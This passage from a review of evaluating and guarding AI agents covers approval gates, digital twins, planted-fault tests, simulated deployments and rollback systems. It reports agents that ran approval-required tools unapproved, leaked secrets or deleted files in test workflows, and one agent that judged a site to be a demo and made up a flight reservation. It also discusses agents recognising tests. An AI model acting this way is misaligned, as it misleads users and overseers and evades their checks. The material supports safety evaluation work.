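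Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested a different part of the method on a twin of the Greek transmission network. Control-room staff ask questions, and a language model chooses from nine approved tools to answer them. Three need the operator's approval. When the model proposes one of these, a control layer holds the request and issues a single-use token tied to that operator, session, tool and exact set of inputs. The tool runs only when the operator approves, which uses up the token.

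Across 1,416 runs, none of the four language models ran a tool without the approval it needed. Without the control layer, one of the same models ran these tools unapproved in all 45 runs where approval was required. But the tools only simulate a line failure or start a forecast, and the test program gave the approvals itself. Nothing on the real grid could switch, so the experiment doesn't show that the twin would stop a harmful switching command.

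A command can also be wrong even when that exact command has been approved. In three runs of the main test, the operator asked to simulate the failure of two lines, but the model requested approval for only one.

The Greek twin also models the grid only roughly, dividing the total measured demand equally among 20 points on the network. Real demand is uneven, so the errors at individual points could easily exceed the 20% that Rafy tested. This approximation may be acceptable for a prototype that answers questions, but a twin that authorizes switching would need measurements from each point.

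### Coverage and detection

A gate can miss a harmful command because the twin doesn't model that kind of harm, or because the twin models it but doesn't detect it in this case. Coverage is the share of harm types that the twin models. Detection is the share of harmful commands of those types that the gate blocks.

Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands, of which 20 are harmful. The twin models 70% of harm types, and all types are equally common, so it could in principle catch 14 of the 20. If it detects 95% of those, it catches about 13, and about seven get through. In general, the number that get through is

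H × (1 − c × d)

where H is the number of harmful commands, c is coverage and d is detection.

| Coverage | Detection | Harmful commands caught | Harmful commands that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| 70% | 100% | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 95% | 17.1 | 2.9 |

Perfect detection would stop less than one more harmful command, while raising coverage to 90% would stop about four more. A one-point gain in either has a similar effect here, but detection can rise by only five points, compared with 30 for coverage. A team that has spent months refining its collision model may therefore gain more by starting to model spills.

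Harm types are rarely equally common. If the 30% of types that the twin doesn't model account for half of the 20 harmful commands, between 10 and 11 get through. An operator should therefore weight each type by how often it occurs, and separately assess rare types that would do severe damage.

If the gate also blocks 2% of the 980 harmless commands, it produces about 20 false alarms alongside 13 correct ones, so most of the blocked commands that a person reviews would be harmless.

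### Measuring a gate with planted faults

An operator can measure coverage by deliberately submitting harmful commands and counting how many the gate blocks, rather than by waiting for accidents. Someone who didn't build the twin should first list the ways the equipment could do damage, using incident records, repair bills and the experience of maintenance staff. A list drawn from the twin would leave out the harms it doesn't model.

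The tester then writes several commands that would cause each kind of harm, mixes them with ordinary ones and sends them all to the gate with the equipment disconnected. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test, with a predicted outcome for each script. If the gate blocks all 60 planted faults of one type, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate for that type is about 5%. This holds only if real faults of that type resemble the planted ones.

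If a planted fault never reaches the gate, the gate can appear to have caught it, so Mylonas and colleagues did not score runs in which their planted fault never appeared. They also switched off one protection at a time to see what each contributed, which testing only the full system can't show. Without the check on a request's inputs, 18 of 36 malformed requests went through, so something else was stopping the other 18.

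The harmless commands should include unusual ones, because a gate can approve every routine script and still block the first unfamiliar experiment. Wang and colleagues want to replace their list of forbidden code with a list of permitted code. This would close some of the gaps their test scripts exploited, but they expect it to reject some legitimate scripts. Reporting both error rates would show whether the change was worthwhile.

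*Safe-SDL* also recommends tracking false alarms and the time from detecting a hazard to acting on it. It uses "coverage" differently, to mean the share of intended operations that the laboratory can perform safely. A laboratory could score well on that measure even if its twin misses many kinds of harm.

### When the twin is out of date

Errors in the twin reduce detection even for harms it models. In Rafy's experiment, the twin modelled overloaded lines, but the gate still released 30% of unsafe actions when the lines' real ratings were 20% lower than the ratings in the twin. If detection in the example fell from 95% to 70% for the same reason, about ten of the 20 harmful commands would get through.

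The twin's check can also be out of date by the time the equipment acts. Suppose a technician puts a bottle in the arm's path just after the check. The command hasn't changed, so its token is still valid, and the arm hits the bottle. Reserving the arm doesn't prevent this, because a reservation only stops other programs from using it. Software previews have a similar problem when someone modifies the live system before the previewed change is applied.

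Checking the state again immediately before the action narrows this gap. In *Self-Building Labs*, the software recorded the pipetting robot's state before each command. Requests can also expire. In Mylonas and colleagues' system, the operator has five minutes by default to approve one. That is reasonable for a forecast but would be too long for a switching command, since a line can fail in seconds. An operator could also tie each permission to the measurements it was based on, so that a significant change in any of them cancels the permission.

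Testers can also plant this kind of fault. They might move the plate holder by three millimetres without updating the twin, or unplug a sensor so that it keeps reporting its last value, and then check whether the gate still approves the movement. During these tests, the gripper should be empty and the arm should move slowly.

*Safe-SDL* recommends comparing the twin's predictions with measurements after every action and restricting the equipment if the two keep differing. If a robot arm repeatedly places a plate a millimetre to the left of the predicted position, someone can recalibrate the arm before the error grows. But this comparison needs a sensor that measures whatever has drifted, and it reveals the error only after the equipment has acted on a wrong prediction. An operator should therefore measure the relevant conditions directly before an irreversible action, even if the twin has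 been accurate so far.

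## Judging laboratory agents by their experimental results

A digital twin can stop an agent from damaging equipment, but it can't verify the measurement that follows. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a correct safety check led indirectly to a false reading. The paper's system, VERID, keeps a digital twin of a pipetting robot. An agent planned to lower all eight of the robot's tips into a trough of dye. The twin rejected the move because the tips span 72.0 millimetres and the trough is only 71.2 millimetres long, so the agent mixed the dye with seven tips. The new plan passed the twin's check and the robot carried it out, but readings from the wells filled by the eighth tip were 28% to 47% lower than the others.

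The eighth tip was accurate because it had stayed dry during mixing. Mixing had coated the insides of the other seven with concentrated dye, which later washed into the wells and added about 41% to each dose. The agent worked this out by mixing again with the first tip dry instead of the eighth, which moved the apparent shortfall to the first tip.

Repeating the original procedure would not have exposed the error. If a measurement has a constant bias b and a random scatter σ, the average of n repeats has an expected squared error of

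b² + σ²/n

With dry tips, the readings varied by only 1.4% from tip to tip. Averaging a hundred repeats would cut that scatter to 0.14% but would not change the 41% bias.

### Four levels of success

A laboratory agent can succeed at one level and fail at the next:

| Level | What has to be true | How the chemical screen could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Valid protocol | The equipment can carry out the instructions as written | The script names a well that the plate doesn't have |
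| Safe execution | The equipment carries them out without doing damage | The arm drops the plate |
| Reliable measurement | The reading reflects what is in the sample | Residue from one well raises the reading for the next |
| Correct conclusion | The claim is true and the readings support it | The agent picks the oxidant that uses up the most starting material, not the one that makes the most dye |

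Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, propose a similar division, counting actions, valid experiments, campaigns and confirmed claims separately. They object to a single overall score because poor execution and a poor choice of experiment both lower it, so it can't show which to fix.

Results can differ even between the first two levels. R&D World reports that the agent system AutoLabs produced instructions that loaded every time for four of five test experiments, but the full robot could completely carry out only two of the five.

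Losses at each level also compound. Suppose 98% of an agent's protocols are valid, 95% of those run safely, 80% of those runs give a reliable measurement, and 90% of those measurements lead to a correct conclusion. The agent succeeds at all four levels 67% of the time, but a developer who counts completed runs would report a 93% success rate.

### A-Lab and its new materials

The best-known dispute about such a result concerns A-Lab, a robotic laboratory run by the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In November 2023 its developers reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new inorganic materials within days. Robots mixed and baked powders, and software identified the products by X-ray diffraction, in which X-rays scatter in a pattern that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Outside researchers doubted both that the diffraction data identified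 the products and that the products were new.

The first doubt is that different structures can give similar diffraction patterns. A predicted compound might have two metals in fixed, alternating positions, while the powder produced has the same metals scattered at random over those positions. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) explains that powder diffraction can distinguish the two only if someone fits both an ordered and a disordered model to the data. Software that tries only the predicted structure can find a good match even when the powder is disordered.

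No instrument can settle the second doubt, because a compound may be missing from the standard database of crystal structures even though chemists described it in print long ago. The same paper cites a later project that made seven of its 16 targets, six of which had already been reported.

A-Lab's developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, replied in *Author Correction*. They re-analysed the X-ray diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed the platform's conclusion for 36 of its 40 reported successes. Diffraction alone could not settle the other four, so they dropped them from the total. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They wrote that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

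The correction reasonably answers the doubts about identification, and reviewers checked the new analysis. That analysis used the same diffraction patterns, though, so it could fix a misreading but not add information the patterns lacked. The correction also gives up the claim of novelty that made the paper famous. The figure of 36 out of 40 covers only the reported successes. To learn how often A-Lab judges its products correctly, an evaluator would also need to re-examine the reported failures, since the software may have missed some targets that the robots did make.

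### Better binders that stuck to everything

Google's agents encountered a misleading measurement of another kind while designing aptamers, short strands of DNA that bind to a chosen protein. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026) had the agents design about 1,000 strands in each of three rounds, with the muscle protein myoglobin as one target. People did the bench work, fixing the protein to magnetic beads, mixing in the strands, pulling out the beads and sequencing the DNA that came with them. A strand that binds well should be more common on the beads than in the original mixture.

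| Round | All strands at least twice as common on the beads | New designs that bound after correction for plain beads | Specificity for myoglobin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% | 10.2% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 12.4% | 3.7% | 19.1% |
| 3 | 29.9% | 33.5% | 72.4% |

The controls showed that round 2 was much worse than round 1, although it was almost twice as good by the raw measure in the first column. Some strands stuck to beads that carried no protein, and strands designed for other targets bound to myoglobin more often (13.9%) than strands designed for it (9.3%).

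An agent analysing the data found that 97% of the unspecific binders were likely to fold into a G-quadruplex, a compact, four-stranded shape that sticks to many surfaces. For round 3, the agents switched most of their designs to other shapes, and specificity recovered. Without the controls, they would have had good reason to order more of the sticky strands. A separate prediction program, trained on early rounds without the bead correction, learned to treat the building blocks of G-quadruplexes as a sign of success, and its predictions for later rounds were inversely related to the results.

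The round 3 figure is still less certain than it looks. Random sequences never registered as hits, which suggests that false positives are uncommon. But none of the four previously published myoglobin binders worked in the test either, so they may not bind under the conditions used, or the test may miss some real binders. Cutts and colleagues also made eight strands individually and measured them by a second method, but all eight were for thrombin, not myoglobin. Six bound more as the dose rose, while the other two stayed near the baseline. If myoglobin hits fail at a similar rate, a fair number of the 184 hits in round 3 are not useful binders.

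### Room lights and a diamond

The controls changed the result in the myoglobin screen, but in a study of quantum spins in diamond they changed only how much the result mattered. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues (2026) gave agents the roles of a research group, including a principal investigator, an experimentalist and a manager. People built the apparatus and set its operating limits. The agents worked with crystal defects whose spins respond to microwave pulses and affect how brightly the diamond glows.

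They derived a law for predicting that response. A laboratory needs exactly L² + 1 calibration measurements, or ten for three pulses, to predict the average signal after any sequence of up to L pulses when only their phases vary. The agents planned to measure ten sequences and predict four others. The principal investigator rejected the first design because ordinary interpolation could have predicted the same four signals, so a success would not have favoured the law. In the second design, the law and two interpolation methods gave different predictions.

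The first main run met all ten of the accuracy criteria that the agents had fixed in advance. But it failed a control in which shifting the phase of every pulse by the same amount should have left the signal unchanged. The signal had risen 7.6% over the morning and jumped another 2.9% at 11:48, when someone switched on the room lights. The agents had made their experiment more vulnerable to such changes by replacing an earlier plan, which used randomised 66-second cycles, with two programs that alternated every ten minutes, so each program sampled the drifting signal at different times.

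The principal investigator declared the run inconclusive. The agents changed the procedure but kept the criteria. After one failed pilot and one successful one, they ran the experiment again for six hours, and it passed all the criteria and controls. The main quantity was measured at 40.0 ± 0.4 units, while the law predicted 39.7 ± 1.3 and interpolation predicted zero.

So the first run pointed to the right answer, but its evidence was unreliable. An evaluator who compared only the agents' final claim with the truth would have given that run full marks, and would also have rewarded an agent that ignored the failed control.

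The agents deserve credit for stopping, but they also set the criteria and judged the results. The principal investigator worked from the experimentalist's written reports, while the raw photon counts stayed on the instrument's computer, so a mistake in a report could have gone unnoticed in every later review. Having a person repeat the analysis from the raw counts would be a more independent check.

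A single study also can't show how often agents notice such problems. *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026) suggests a way to measure this. In one of its three diamond experiments, the agent needed a person to suggest that a calibration offset might explain the data. The researchers turned that situation into a test and scored whether the agent identified the cause. One answer listed a frequency error among several possibilities but failed because it didn't connect the error to calibration. Tests like this are easy to repeat, and they test judgement that a completed run doesn't reveal.

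### Checking the dye ranking

Liu and colleagues' oxidant screen had more outside checks. The plate's 28 wells held six oxidant systems at four concentrations each, plus four controls. In the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, almost eight and a half hours, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's requests, including an attempt to inject a sample before the researcher switched on its access to the instrument.

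The agent got usable data from 26 wells and flagged the other two as probable failed transfers. It ranked potassium permanganate first by a wide margin. The best wells of the next three oxidant systems gave about 7% to 8% as much dye as permanganate. Measurement uncertainty was about 13% of each value, too large to rank those three.

Several checks supported this result, each covering a different kind of mistake:

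- The researchers measured the peaks again in the instrument maker's software, which gave the same ranking. This checked the agent's arithmetic, but it used the same recordings.
- Three organic chemists reviewed the agent's identification of the dye and found it consistent with the data.
- The researchers synthesised the dye separately and ran it through the instrument. It matched the peak that the agent had identified, which is stronger evidence than agreement among reviewers.

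Nobody repeated the reactions, so none of these checks would reveal a well that had received too much oxidant. This matters little for the choice of oxidant, because permanganate's best well gave at least 12 times as much dye as any other system's. But the claim that the highest concentration of permanganate works best depends on a single well.

The physical run also couldn't show whether the agent is good at choosing what to measure, because the researcher had asked it to measure every well. Liu and colleagues therefore replayed the recorded data in 23 simulated campaigns, revealing a well's result only when the agent selected it. The agent never found the best well with one or two injections. It succeeded in two of three campaigns with four injections, and in all 14 campaigns with eight or more. Eight wells chosen at random would include the best one 29% of the time.

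Random choice is a weak baseline, as the researchers acknowledge. A chemist with a simple plan, such as testing the highest concentration of each oxidant first, would have found the best well within six injections. The agent typically took about seven. When it had enough injections to test the whole plate, it went through the wells in order and reached the best one on its 21st injection. Replayed data also can't show how new reactions would have turned out, a limit that a later section discusses.

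### What people still do

A more ambitious laboratory, AutoDNA at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, appeared in *Nature* in November 2026. Its agents turn a written request into an experiment and run it on more than 20 kinds of instrument. In the longest demonstration, AutoDNA stored digital data in 78 strands of DNA, sequenced them and recovered the data exactly. This took 11,382 hardware operations over about 203.5 hours, according to a Chinese news report, 网易科技's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026).

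Storing data is a good test because the correct answer is known, but recovering the data exactly doesn't mean that every step went well. In a separate experiment, AutoDNA improved its method of building DNA until each step worked 97.8% of the time on average, about as well as methods tuned by human experts. If each step adds one base, only about a quarter of strands 60 bases long would come out complete at that rate. Data storage can tolerate such losses because a system can make many copies of each strand and add redundancy to the code, but a medical test may not be able to. AutoDNA also found and confirmed a cancer mutation in one patient's sample, but one sample can't show how often it would report a mutation that isn't there.

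During the storage run, people mainly cleared waste and restocked supplies when the system prompted them, according to 网易科技. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, adds that people prepared the reagents, stepped in after a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. "A few" is too vague for deciding whether to leave such a laboratory unattended over a weekend. Five failures during the storage run, for example, would mean one about every 41 hours. Xu and colleagues mark anything a report doesn't mention as unrecorded, not absent, and evaluators should do the same for interventions.

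A-Lab needs similar help three years after its first results. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty supply of powder stops the work. The system then alerts a graduate student, who can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. Sisson also reports that the laboratory works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but that figure is of little use for judging cost unless the students' night work is also counted.

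Some human interventions contribute more to the result than others. In another VERID experiment, an agent was supposed to halve the concentration of a dye at each of 11 steps. It noticed that most dyes were falling by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5 and suspected poor mixing. At 1.5 per step, the last well would have been about 24 times too strong. A person watching the video found that the tips were working at the very bottom of the wells, where dense dye collected and the floor sometimes blocked them. Raising the tips by 1.5 millimetres brought the factor to between 1.92 and 1.99. The agent noticed the error but a person found the cause, so an evaluation that counted this intervention the same as emptying the waste bin would overstate what the agent can do.

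### What to record

A sound evaluation of the chemical screen could start by using more of the plate. Liu and colleagues used 28 wells of a 96-well plate. Three copies of each would fill 84 wells and show how much the reactions themselves vary, provided that someone prepares the copies separately and places them at random. The remaining 12 wells could hold blanks, known amounts of dye, and a few samples with deliberate faults, such as a well that should contain oxidant but doesn't. At 15 minutes per injection, measuring the full plate would take 24 hours instead of seven.

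The agent shouldn't know which wells are the planted ones. Blinding it completely is harder, because an agent that chooses what to measure next has to know what the wells contain. One solution is to have a second copy of the agent interpret the readings under coded labels, without access to the plan. Delley and colleagues blinded the whole task in a test where the agent had to work out the composition of four unknown food-dye mixtures from camera images. A separate instrument measured sealed samples to score the answers. In one run, the agent's error score, where zero is perfect, rose from 247 to 307 over four rounds of experiments. Its answers got worse as it gathered more data, which nobody could have seen without the sealed samples. A later agent that inherited its notes scored 58 on the next set of mixtures, although one run of each is weak evidence that the notes helped.

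The scoring also has to leave room for "inconclusive". If a wrong claim and an admission of doubt both earn nothing, the agent does best by always claiming something. Suppose instead that a correct claim earns one point, "inconclusive" earns zero and a wrong claim loses c points. An agent that is right with probability p then gains from making a claim only if

p − c(1 − p) > 0, so p > c/(1 + c)

With c = 4, an agent should make a claim only when it is more than 80% sure. Always answering "inconclusive" would score zero, so an agent couldn't win that way.

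The record should include failed runs and wasted material because they belong in the denominator of any success rate. The oxidant screen took 32 injections, including one blank, to get usable data from 26 wells. The diamond study reports its rejected run and its failed pilot, without which a reader would see only a success. For each human intervention, the log should give the time, the minutes spent and whether the person restocked, repaired or explained something. Only explanations count against the agent's scientific judgement, but all three add to the cost of running the laboratory.

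Checking every claim by an independent method would use up much of the time that automation saves. A laboratory can check a random sample instead, but a small sample leaves the error rate uncertain. If an agent makes 40 claims and chemists check ten at random and confirm them all, the 95% upper limit on the agent's error rate is still roughly one in four. The laboratory therefore needs to confirm each claim it plans to act on, for instance by ordering a kilogram of permanganate.

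## Dry runs, staged changes and rollback in software and infrastructure

A database can be copied in minutes, unlike a half-used plate of laboratory samples. Agents that change live software can therefore try out their changes first, and their operators can often undo them. These methods still fail in several ways, mostly because the preview, the copy or the saved state leaves out something that matters in the live system.

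Suppose several research groups share a database of results. One column stores concentrations as text, such as "5 mM". An agent has to write a migration, a script that changes a database's structure. The script adds a column of numbers, converts the old entries and deletes the text column. The agent then emails the other groups about the change. But 40 entries contain the word "saturated", which the script can't convert, so deleting the text column would lose them.

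### Four ways to try out the migration

A preview lists a script's commands without running them. A chemist who reads it can object to deleting a column or notice that the script names the wrong table. If the script also converts data and 40 entries can't be converted, the preview won't reveal them, because the conversion hasn't run.

The agent could instead run the whole task against simulated tools, with a program generating the database's replies. The tester can make the conversion fail and see whether the agent stops or deletes the text column anyway. This tests the agent's judgement, but it won't reveal the bad entries either, because the replies don't come from the real data.

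A rehearsal runs the real script on a copy of the database, where the conversion fails on the same 40 entries as it would in the live database. The tester has to disconnect the copy from the mail server, or the other groups will get an email about a change that hasn't happened.

Some databases can run a migration script on live data inside a transaction, which hides the changes from other users until a final commit. A check before the commit can cancel all the changes if any converted entry is blank. The transaction doesn't cover email, so cancelling the migration won't recall any email the agent has already sent.

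GitHub's guide to automated workflows helps in choosing between a preview and a rehearsal. A preview is usually enough when the main risk is a poor decision, such as deleting a column that people still use, but a rehearsal is necessary when the write itself could go wrong. The guide also recommends saving each proposal when the agent makes it, so that maintainers can later compare it with what people decided. They should record who made each later correction, because a correction made by another automated workflow is poor evidence that the agent was wrong.

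### Making up the tools' replies

Simulated tools are useful for tests that would be reckless on a real system. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes ToolEmu, an earlier benchmark that used emulated tools to put agents in situations where a mistake could leak private data or lose money. It is difficult to make the tools' replies realistic enough that the agent behaves as it would in real use.

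OpenAI's deployment simulation method replays past conversations from real use, with a new model in place of the old one, to estimate before release how often the new model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the method correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time, counting only kinds whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A baseline built from deliberately difficult prompts was right 54% of the time.

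Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their behaviour depends on files, network services and other things outside the conversation. The website gmagazine reports that OpenAI used 120,000 records of its employees' work with agents based on GPT-5.4 to simulate coding agents based on GPT-5.5. Another language model supplied the tools' replies, with access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only connections to other services. When the replies were produced this way, a model that tried to tell the simulated runs from real ones scored 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

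That is good evidence that the runs looked real, but a realistic reply can still be wrong. If the simulator returns "migration complete" when the real script would have failed on 40 entries, nothing about the run looks suspicious. The records probably also help less when the new agent does something the old one never tried, which is what a tester most wants to see. An operator would learn more from comparing the number of damaging tool calls in the simulation with the number after release.

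### Agents that recognize a test

An agent may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is in a simulation. Baek and colleagues, from the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, looked for this in a joint test of how agents handle sensitive data. Each institute built its own environment and ran the same three agents ten times on each of 12 routine tasks, such as processing a refund, for a total of 720 runs across both institutes. Most of the tools were local imitations, so that the agents couldn't do anything irreversible. The testers tried to hide local addresses and file paths that would have revealed the simulation.

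Agents rarely mentioned that they might be in a test, and did so only in a flight-booking task. After its card details were refused, one agent said that the website looked like a demonstration and searched for a test payment button. In another run, the booking site didn't open. The agent decided that it was in a "demo/test environment", made up reservation details and started adding the flights to the user's calendar. If an agent mistook a live website for a demonstration and made up a reservation, the user could arrive at the airport without a ticket.

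The number of cases found is a minimum. Baek and colleagues reviewed a tenth of the runs by hand and then searched other runs for the unusual behaviour they had found, but they would have missed any agent that suspected a test but didn't say so.

Simulations based on real use seem to be harder for models to recognize as tests than conventional benchmarks are. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that models called simulated deployments tests about as often as they called real use a test. gmagazine reports that they identified conventional benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, as tests almost every time.

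A simulation can affect the results even when the agent doesn't recognize it as one. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, one agent met every requirement for correctness and safety in 58% of runs in Singapore's environment but only 35% in Korea's, even though the two institutes had agreed on the tasks and the scoring criteria. Baek and colleagues see the gap as a sign that such tests are hard to reproduce. A developer who tested in only one environment wouldn't know that the agent's score depended so heavily on details of the set-up.

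### Holding back a whole task

A database transaction can hold back one script's changes, but an agent's task may also involve files, shell commands and messages. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the whole task. In its example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a password-like key, summarizes them, writes a note and prepares a message for the team's Slack channel. Each step looks reasonable by itself, and the problem appears only when someone traces the message back to the logs and finds that it may reveal the key.

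Cordon works as follows:

1. It intercepts every tool call before the tool runs.
2. It makes changes to files in a shadow copy. The agent's later steps read from this copy, so the agent sees its own changes while everyone else sees the original files.
3. It puts messages and other outward actions in an outbox instead of sending them.
4. It records which results the agent used to produce each change and message.
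5. When the task is finished, it checks the whole sequence against a set of rules. For example, nothing derived from a secret may go to an unauthorized recipient.
6. If the sequence passes, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and sends the messages. If it fails, Cordon discards both. Some actions wait for a person's approval, which applies only to that action and recipient for a limited time.

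The Cordon team built 45 risky workflows by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of harm, such as deleting many files or sending out a disguised secret. The agent, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, caused the harm in all 45 when it had no protection. Cordon prevented all 45, while the existing defences, which included sandboxes and output filters, prevented 14, detected five only afterwards and missed 26.

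The comparison favours Cordon because its designers wrote both the workflows and the versions of the rival defences. The workflows test harms that emerge across several steps, which Cordon is meant to detect. Each kind of defence was tested on only five workflows, so 14 out of 45 isn't the score of any one defence or of several working together. Still, the result shows that checking a whole task can catch harms that are hard to see in a single call.

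Cordon didn't stop agents from doing ordinary work. On part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, they scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On part of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line tasks, they scored 100% either way. In the risky workflows, approving every request raised the average time from about 26 seconds to 31. Before using Cordon, an operator would also want to know how often it would interrupt people over harmless actions, which task scores don't show.

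### Commands with hidden effects

Some of the 45 workflows included a command that did more than its name suggested. In one, a routine-looking helper command added a line to a file that controls remote access to the computer. A defence that checks only the tool request would not detect this. Cordon runs the command on a temporary copy of the working files and then checks which files changed, so it found the extra line and blocked the change.

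The same record makes it easier to undo a failed step completely. Chen, Dong and colleagues compared Cordon with the usual Git commands on five scripted failures, each repeated three times:

| Method | Differences left after rollback (median) | Trials in which the task could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset, then clean | 0 | 12 of 15 |

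Git restores the files it tracks but leaves behind new files the agent created. Cleaning the working directory removes those, but in one of the five failures the agent had also changed a file's permissions, which Git didn't restore. Operators planning to rely on Git for rollback should test it on new files and permission changes as well as on edited text.

Cordon can only hold back effects that pass through it. If it can't determine what a plugin does, it either blocks the plugin or records that the action ran outside its control. To save time, its snapshots omit some folders, including the one where Git keeps a project's history, so a harmful change there might not appear in the comparison.

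If the database is a file on the agent's own computer, Cordon can run the migration script on a shadow copy and find the 40 missing values. If the database is on a remote server, the script counts as an outward action. Cordon could keep it in the outbox, but nobody would know whether the conversion works until after the script is released. The operator would still need to rehearse the script on a copy or run it in a database transaction.

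### Undoing repairs that make things worse

Some changes can only be judged on the live system. When an online service is failing, an engineer may have to restart a server to find out whether that helps. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one agent detects the failure, another diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair, and a fourth undoes the repair if it makes matters worse.

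STRATUS measures the severity of a failure, μ, as a weighted sum:

μ = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

Before a repair, STRATUS records the state of the system and its severity, counting a complete outage as infinitely severe. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands. If severity is no higher afterwards, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise the undo agent reverses them, starting with the most recent. For instance, a repair that installs a faulty version of a program might raise severity from 15 to 30, and undoing it returns severity to 15.

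Chen, Pan and colleagues prove that severity never ends higher than it started if every undo works perfectly and no other agent changes the system at the same time. To make undo more dependable, STRATUS refuses actions it can't reverse or replaces them with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup area instead of deleting it. It also tells its agents to dry-run each command where the software allows it.

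The guarantee applies only between repairs. Severity can rise during a repair, and customers experience the higher level even if STRATUS later undoes the change. In one of the paper's examples, the repair shuts down every copy of a service, fixes the program and starts three copies again. Severity goes from 15 to 22 before falling to 11. That may be a good trade during an outage, but a customer's payment could fail while severity is higher.

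The rule also fails to catch harm that triggers no alert. Suppose the migration converts "5 mM" to 5 in a column that should hold moles per litre, making every value a thousand times too large. The servers stay healthy and nobody gets an error message, so severity doesn't change and STRATUS would keep the result. A rule like this needs a measure of severity that accounts for whether the data are correct.

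The STRATUS team tested its system on two benchmarks that introduce faults into imitation cloud services. Using GPT-4o, now an old model, STRATUS repaired nine of 13 failures on AIOpsLab, compared with six for the next best agent. On ITBench it repaired nine of 18, or 50%, compared with 9% for the benchmark's own agent.

Eight of the ITBench successes depended on a flaw in the test. The faults disappeared when the affected part of the service restarted, so STRATUS could clear them by restarting one part after another. As the paper acknowledges, a wrong setting or a broken disk would persist after a restart. The AIOpsLab repairs instead addressed the cause or trigger of each failure.

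The best evidence for undo comes from switching it off:

| Version of STRATUS | Failures repaired in AIOpsLab (of 13) |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 |

Retrying hardly helped unless the agent first returned to the original state, because each failed repair made the next one harder. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for nine successes out of 13 is 42% to 87%. Retrying also takes time, and the service would remain broken while the agent works. STRATUS averaged about 13.5 minutes per problem, compared with less than four for the next best agent.

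*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, recommends rollback of agents' actions, among other practices. It notes that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds.

### Cancelling what the agent can't restore

STRATUS refuses an action that has no undo, but many tasks consist largely of such actions. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, borrow a method from databases called a saga, which pairs each step with another step that compensates for it. To book a trip, an agent might reserve a flight (T₁), a hotel (T₂) and a train (T₃), with a cancellation for each (C₁, C₂, C₃). If the train booking fails, the agent runs the cancellations for the completed steps in reverse order:

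T₁, T₂, T₃ fails, C₂, C₁

The traveller ends up without a trip but may still owe cancellation fees, so the result isn't the same as never having booked.

Chang and Geng tested their system, SagaLLM, on four planning problems in March 2025. In one, a delayed flight forced a family to change its plan for picking up relatives for Thanksgiving dinner. Claude 3.7 on its own produced a new plan that left the oven unattended. SagaLLM addressed this by storing the constraints outside the conversation and having separate agents check each plan. The test covers only planning, where undoing a step means deleting a line from a schedule, which always works. It doesn't show what happens when a hotel refuses to cancel or the agent's refund request times out. A tester should make some of the compensating steps fail on purpose, since they run only when something has already gone wrong.

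### When other people change the data

All these methods become less reliable when someone else is using the system. Suppose the agent corrects its script to handle "saturated", and a preview at 10:00 shows that every entry will now convert. At 10:20, a colleague adds a result with the concentration "trace". When an operator approves the migration at 11:00, the preview is out of date and the script loses the new entry. To prevent this, the script should check the data again within the final transaction and cancel the migration if any entry fails to convert. STRATUS lets only one of its own agents make changes at a time, but this doesn't stop an engineer from changing the same server by hand.

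Undoing a change later can erase good work done since. If the groups add 300 results in the week after the migration, restoring the old copy of the database removes all of them. The recovery tests that Waghmare and Sufi ran on files and databases failed in the same way.

Systems such as Cordon hide changes in a shadow copy until the commit, after which undoing them becomes harder. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) suggests a partial solution in its design for a command line that takes instructions in ordinary language. The command line would change the real files right away and keep the old versions. People could then use the new files immediately and still undo one operation much later, without undoing everything that came after it.

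The longer people wait to undo a change, however, the more later work depends on it. NaSh would give each file a version number, so that it could warn the user if someone had edited the file since the agent did. It couldn't easily detect indirect conflicts. For example, if an agent installs a program and someone later installs another that needs it, removing the first breaks the second, even though nobody has edited the same file twice. Gyawali and colleagues leave such conflicts to the user. They also propose asking the user for permission before any call to an outside service, because the computer can't undo what happens there.

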